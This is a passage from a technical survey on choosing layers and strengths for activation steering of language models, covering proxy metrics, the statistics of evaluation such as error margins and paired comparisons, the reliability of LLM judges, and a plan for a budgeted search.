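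Several of the proxies in earlier sections can lead a search to the wrong setting. Much of A_lin's correlation with steering on Pythia and Gemma came from concepts that barely responded to steering. Probe accuracy can be high at every layer. Even with a shortlist of 15 well-aligned layers, the best utility fell by more than a point in eight of 60 cases.

The relevant correlation between proxy score and utility is therefore the one among settings that survive an initial screening. It is hard to measure because those settings have similar utilities, and noise in the judge's scores makes a real correlation look weaker. A small difference in proxy score between two good layers rarely justifies testing only one of them.

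### When a failed search looks like an unsteerable concept

If every tested setting fails, the search may have missed the right setting, the vector may be poor, or the concept may be impossible to steer with a single vector. *AxBench* shows that these explanations are hard to tell apart.

Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts, taken from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features, at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, the steered model answered ten instructions at 14 strengths. A judge gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the strength and the other five to measure the result. The table gives the average harmonic mean of the three scores.

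| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Robertson and colleagues argue that a concept can look weak in tests like *AxBench* only because the search missed a good setting, since these tests fix the layer or strength or try only a few values. The criticism is fair for the layers, as *AxBench* tried only two for each model. Difference-in-means vectors scored 1.7 times as high at the earlier layer as at the later one on the smaller model, and twice as high on the larger one. A third layer might have scored higher still. On Gemma 2 2B, Robertson and colleagues found a median best layer of 16, about midway between the two that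 *AxBench* tried, although for different concepts.

The search covered a wide enough range of strengths but had little data to choose between them. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 across instructions, the average of five answers has a standard error of 0.31, which is larger than the average score of the difference-in-means vectors. The search would then often choose the wrong strength. Because the final score comes from separate instructions, a wrong choice lowers the reported result instead of inflating it.

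Averaging over 500 concepts gives a reliable comparison of methods, but the result for any one concept is less reliable. If the chosen strength works for 30% of instructions, it has a 17% chance of failing on all five test instructions, and the intervention would then seem not to work for that concept at all.

The trained vectors are the best evidence that many of these concepts were steerable. Like difference-in-means, ReFT-r1 adds a single vector at the same layer and has its strength tuned in the same way, but it learns the vector by training the model to produce responses that contain the concept. It scored at least about twice as high as difference-in-means in all four columns. A low difference-in-means score therefore often reflected a poor vector rather than a limit on steering with one direction.

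In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited the poor results for sparse autoencoders. They chose features by how well their activity matched users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They then tuned each feature over 20 strengths and 20 instructions. On several of the sites' topics, the selected features about matched the benchmark's results for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. The features still scored below prompting.

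Jørgensen and Hansen say that *AxBench* used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose it separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's finer search over strengths was probably not the main reason they improved on the *AxBench* scores. When they tested 100 random features with the original labels, the scores were close to those in *AxBench*, so choosing better features and labels seems to have mattered more. Because they kept at most 50 pairs of features and labels for each topic and layer, their result shows that some features steer well, but not that a typical one does.

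They also found answers that clearly showed the labelled concept, or one very close to it, but received a concept score of 0, which made their harmonic mean 0 too. A strict judge can therefore make a successful intervention look like a failure, just as a lenient one can give gibberish a high score.

A longer search doesn't make steering work well for every concept. Robertson and colleagues ran 50 trials per run and still found that steering did meaningfully worse than prompting on concepts with high granularity, whose direction changes from question to question. The comparison favoured steering, because it used the best steering trial but the average of five prompts. This is much stronger evidence against using a single difference-in-means vector for these concepts than a failure at one or two layers would be.

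The toxicity results for summaries are less conclusive. Braun and colleagues attribute the vector's failure to produce coherent toxic text to the models' safety training, but they picked the layers by rule of thumb rather than by search. On Llama 3B, combining the vector with a prompt made the summaries much more toxic at moderate strengths, so the model was able to write toxic text. Safety training may well explain why the vector failed on its own, but a poor choice of layer could have contributed.

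## How should a chosen setting be checked against full evaluation?

A chosen setting needs a full evaluation on prompts that were not used to build the vector or choose the setting. About 400 prompts are enough to measure a success rate of 85% to within 3.5 percentage points. The proxy also needs checking, because one that worked for one concept can fail on another. This requires running full sweeps on several concepts and comparing the proxy with simpler searches that use the same total compute.

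### Three sets of prompts

Building the vector, choosing the setting and testing the result each require a separate set of prompts. The vector reflects peculiarities of the prompts used to build it, so a setting chosen on those prompts may suit only them. Separate test prompts avoid the inflated score that comes from picking the best of many noisy results.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compare 23 methods of controlling a model. They choose each method's strength on the same prompts they report results on, and acknowledge that this may make the results optimistic. The bias is probably small, because each method uses a single strength for up to 500 concepts. Chance can inflate the result more when a user picks the best of 20 settings for one concept.

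The final prompts should also include kinds of input missing from the earlier ones. Yang and colleagues tuned strengths on English prompts and then tested them on other languages. The table shows their results for difference-in-means vectors on Gemma 2 2B, as changes in score from the unsteered model, on scales from 0 to 2.

| | English | Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in concept score | 0.31 | 0.31 |
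| Loss of relevance | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Loss of fluency | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The concept was expressed equally well in every language, but the damage more than doubled, which the concept score alone would not have shown.

### Full-length responses and separate scores

Every setting on the final shortlist should be tested on responses as long as those users will see, since repetitive loops and invented facts can appear late. Scores for concept, coherence and side effects should be reported separately. Yang and colleagues average eleven measures of side effects for their main comparison, which is convenient for ranking methods but risky for approving a setting. If resistance to harmful requests fell by 55 points and the other ten measures stayed the same, the average would fall by only five points.

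Detecting rare harms takes many prompts. If the steered model refuses all of 100 harmful requests, its true compliance rate could still be as high as 3%. With 400 refusals out of 400, the upper limit is about 0.75%.

Testing the unsteered model with an ordinary instruction to show the concept is also worthwhile, because a sentence in the system prompt might be enough. In tests by Yang and colleagues, no activation steering method achieved a higher concept score than their main prompting method without causing more side effects. They used layer 20 for all single-layer methods, so a better layer might have narrowed the gap.

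### How many prompts?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test prompts as a random sample from all the prompts that someone might have used. If a share p of n responses succeed, the standard error and the 95% margin are:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

margin = 1.96 × standard error

For a success rate of 85% on 32 prompts, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 32) = 0.063, so the margin is about 12 points. The margin halves each time the number of prompts quadruples.

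A comparison of two settings has its own requirement. To detect a true difference of δ in 80% of tests, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, Miller's formula gives:

n = 7.85 × s² / δ²

Here s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two settings' scores on the same prompt. The last column of the table assumes that s is 30 points.

| Prompts | Margin for a success rate of 85% | Smallest difference usually detected |
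|---|---|---|
| 32 | ±12.4 points | 14.9 points |
| 100 | ±7.0 points | 8.4 points |
| 400 | ±3.5 points | 4.2 points |

These margins rely on a normal approximation, which is poor for small samples. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If all 32 responses succeed, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 32 successes out of 32, the Wilson interval is 89% to 100%. For 27 out of 32 (84%), it is 68% to 93%, while the normal approximation gives 72% to 97%.

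The prompts also have to be independent. Forty questions in ten wordings each give less information than 400 different questions. Miller found this effect on a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but allowing for the repeated questions raised it to 1.62.

When a model samples its tokens at random, generating several responses to each prompt also reduces noise. In an example from Miller, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, a second response to each prompt reduces the variance by a third. Doubling the number of prompts would halve the variance, so new prompts are the better use of rollouts if they are available.

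Turning off random sampling is not a substitute, because always taking the most likely token changes the behaviour under test and, in the same example, gives no lower variance than one sampled response. The final test should use the sampling settings that users will have.

### Comparing two settings on the same prompts

Suppose that setting A succeeds on 85 of 100 prompts and setting B on 78. If they ran on different prompts, the seven-point difference would have a margin of 10.7 points, so it could easily be chance. Running both settings on the same prompts gives more information:

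| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 76 | 9 |
| A fails | 2 | 13 |

The 89 prompts where both settings succeed or both fail favour neither setting. The standard error now comes from the per-prompt differences, each of which is 1, 0 or −1, and the margin falls to 6.4 points.

The evidence for A over a tie is weaker than the normal approximation behind this margin suggests, because the settings gave different results on only 11 prompts. If A and B were equally good, each of those prompts would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 would occur 6.5% of the time. With 400 prompts in the same proportions, the split would be 36 to 8, which would almost never happen by chance.

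*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates the benefit of pairing, which means comparing models on the same problems, for a coding test with 164 problems. With separate samples, a difference between models has to reach 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to eight points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between two and four. It is therefore worth testing every setting in a search, and the unsteered model, on the same prompts.

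### Testing the proxy

To test a proxy, a researcher can run a full sweep on several concepts, use the proxy to choose from the same settings, and measure how much better the sweep's best setting performs than the proxy's choice. Recovery share is a useful but very incomplete summary of this comparison. The table summarizes the free-text results of Hundia and colleagues, using the best of the three layers with the highest d′. Pooled recovery is the total gain across all 15 combinations of model and behaviour, divided by the total gain available. Losses are on a scale from 0 to 1.

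| Activations taken from | Median recovery | Pooled recovery | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All response tokens | 100% | 92% | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Last prompt token | 99% | 90% | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Last response token | 90% | 72% | 0.10 | 0.33 |

In one case the proxy's choice lost 0.26, about a quarter of the scale, even though the median was 100%. The worst case matters most to a user with only one concept to steer.

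Recovery share also becomes unstable when steering barely helps. For survival instinct, using vectors averaged over all response tokens, two models have almost the same recovery share:

| | Unsteered | Chosen | Best | Recovery share | Loss | Share if the chosen score changes by ±0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 51% | 0.26 | 47% to 55% |
| Qwen | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 50% | 0.03 | 17% to 83% |

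On Llama, where the available gain was 0.53, the proxy missed a much better setting. On Qwen, the available gain was only 0.06, so the proxy could not have missed much. Any error in the chosen score is divided by the available gain, so a tiny error in that score on Qwen moves the share by 33 points. Errors in the other two scores make the share even less stable.

One solution is to report the absolute loss for every concept, but the recovery share only where the available gain is clearly larger than the noise. Yang and colleagues similarly leave out methods whose English gain is below 0.1 when they report the ratio of gains in other languages to gains in English. It is also useful to report the rank correlation between the proxy and the full evaluation, both for all settings and for those that passed a basic screening.

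Testing a few concepts can show that a proxy is bad, but not that it is reliable. In Robertson and colleagues' experiments, restricting the search to 15 layers reduced utility by more than one point in eight of 60 cases. At that failure rate, a researcher who tested five cases would see no failures about half the time. Even 20 tests without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of 14%.

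Full sweeps of five concepts on Gemma 3 27B would take about 210 hours at the speed Robertson and colleagues report. Testing every third layer at five strengths would take about 40 hours. But this coarser sweep may miss the best setting, which would make the proxy look better than it is.

### Baselines with the same total compute

To show how much the proxy contributes, the comparison should include a randomly chosen layer, a fixed middle layer and a random search over all settings, each with the same number of rollouts for tuning the strength. A single random draw is a noisy baseline, as the TopoSteer experiments showed. A researcher who has the results of a full sweep can simulate thousands of random searches without generating more text.

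Random search is hard to beat when good settings are common. If 10% of settings are good enough, 20 random trials will include at least one of them 88% of the time, and five trials will 41% of the time. A proxy therefore helps most when the budget is small or good settings are rare.

The total should include any data needed to train the proxy. SteerBoost's 337,500 training responses for one model equal 3,375 full evaluations of 100 responses each. Even spread over 100 concepts, they would add about 34 evaluations to each search. d′ adds almost nothing to the total. The responses used to build the vector don't affect the comparison if every method uses the same vector.

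Some trials should also go to settings the proxy rejected, in case the best layer is outside the shortlist. If a fifth of the rejected layers are better than anything on the shortlist, testing three rejected layers at random will find at least one of these better layers 49% of the time, provided the search also finds a suitable strength there. Spacing the tested layers out is sensible because neighbouring layers often behave alike.

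### How far to trust the judge

All these calculations treat the judge's scores as correct. Robertson and colleagues had three judges score the same 88,000 responses, and the average concept score was 59.2 from Gemma 3 12B, 47.7 from GPT-4.1 mini and 40.1 from Nova 2 Lite. A rule that accepted only settings with a concept score above 50 would therefore be much stricter with Nova 2 Lite than with Gemma 3 12B.

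The judges agreed more about which settings were stronger. Their average concept scores for each setting correlated at 0.82 to 0.94. Their coherence scores correlated at 0.97, but the rank correlations were only 0.52 to 0.76 because many settings scored between 90 and 100. The judges therefore agreed on which settings made the model incoherent, but agreed less on how to rank the coherent ones. This is consistent with their choosing the same best setting for only nine of the 20 concepts.

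Adding more prompts doesn't reduce the error that comes from using a particular judge. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score on a safety test. Differences between judges on particular responses accounted for another 17%, and the wording of the judge's instructions for less than 0.5%. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small. Messing recommends a small pilot in which several judges score the same responses. A judge can change which setting scores best if it is stricter with some settings than with others, while uniform strictness has little effect on the comparison.

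Agreement among judges doesn't prove that they are right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on tasks where 100 people had labelled each item. The models made so many of the same mistakes that the panel carried only about as much information as two independent votes. On one task, the panel's unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. Averaging several judges can cancel out their individual quirks, as Messing suggests, but not the errors they share. The tasks were about logical relations between sentences, and no one has measured how often judges make the same mistakes on steered text.

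### When people should score the responses

In two comparisons with human ratings, model judges agreed less with people on broad concepts and on a model that steering barely affected. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), people rated 432 steered responses, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the judge's. The correlation was 0.96 for the most specific concepts and 0.81 for the broadest. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.66 between the judge's ratings of analogy quality and those of 15 people. For the Llama model, where steering had little effect, the correlation was 0.50.

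*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares judge and human scores for 1,200 texts. Agreement was adequate for concept and fluency but weaker for following instructions. For example, a model given the prompt "Explain a belief" might define the word "belief". The judge accepted such answers, but the human raters did not.

Judges can also agree on average while disagreeing about individual responses. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), two judges measured almost the same improvement for the main method, 15.25% and 15.42%, but they agreed on only 73% of individual comparisons, not counting ties.

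Human raters should score a sample of responses if the concept is broad, the gain is small, or two automated judges favor different settings. They should also score one before anyone relies on a setting where a mistake could cause harm. A reasonable sample is 100 prompts, with both finalists' responses shown in random order and without labels. If the judge's scores match the human raters' on 85% of the responses from one setting, the margin of error on that rate is about seven percentage points.

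### A plan for 20 settings

Suppose a user has one new concept and enough compute for 20 full evaluations of 100 responses each. Generating these 2,000 responses on Gemma 3 27B takes about 90 minutes at the speed Robertson and colleagues report, not counting the time to build the vector, though small batches may be slower. The user chooses d′ as the proxy and converts all strengths to the relative scale so that they are comparable across layers.

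| Stage | What to test | Prompts each | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | Three layers with the highest d′, four strengths each | 25 | 300 |
| First round | Three rejected layers, two strengths each | 25 | 150 |
| First round | Best setting from an earlier concept | 25 | 25 |
| First round | Unsteered model | 25 | 25 |
| Second round | Best three settings and the unsteered model | 75 more | 300 |
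| Final test | Chosen setting, unsteered model, and unsteered model with an instruction | 400 new | 1,200 |

In the first round, the user tests 20 settings, including the unsteered model (strength 0), and drops any with more than three broken responses out of 25, a limit similar to Hundia and colleagues'. If score differences between two settings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of their mean difference is six points after this round and three points after the second, when each finalist has 100 responses. Among the finalists that keep at least 90% of the unsteered model's coherence, the user then picks the one with the highest concept score.

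The final test takes 60% of the budget. A user who can accept a margin of seven points could run the final test on 100 prompts and use the other 900 responses for the search. Side-effect tests are extra, but they only need to be run on the chosen setting and the unsteered model.

Some results should lead to more searching:

| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| A rejected layer reaches the second round | Test its neighbours, then layers across the rest of the model |
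| The best strength is the highest or lowest tried | Extend the range at that layer |
| Responses stay coherent but never show the concept | Try higher strengths |
| Responses break down before the concept appears, at every layer | Rebuild the vector from other tokens, then search all layers |
| The final score is more than ten points below the score in the first two rounds | Choose again with more varied prompts |

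Running the first round on another 20 settings takes 500 responses. The search is best widened before the final test, while the 400 final prompts are still unused. If results on those prompts influence another choice, the next final test needs new prompts, because the old ones have become part of the search.
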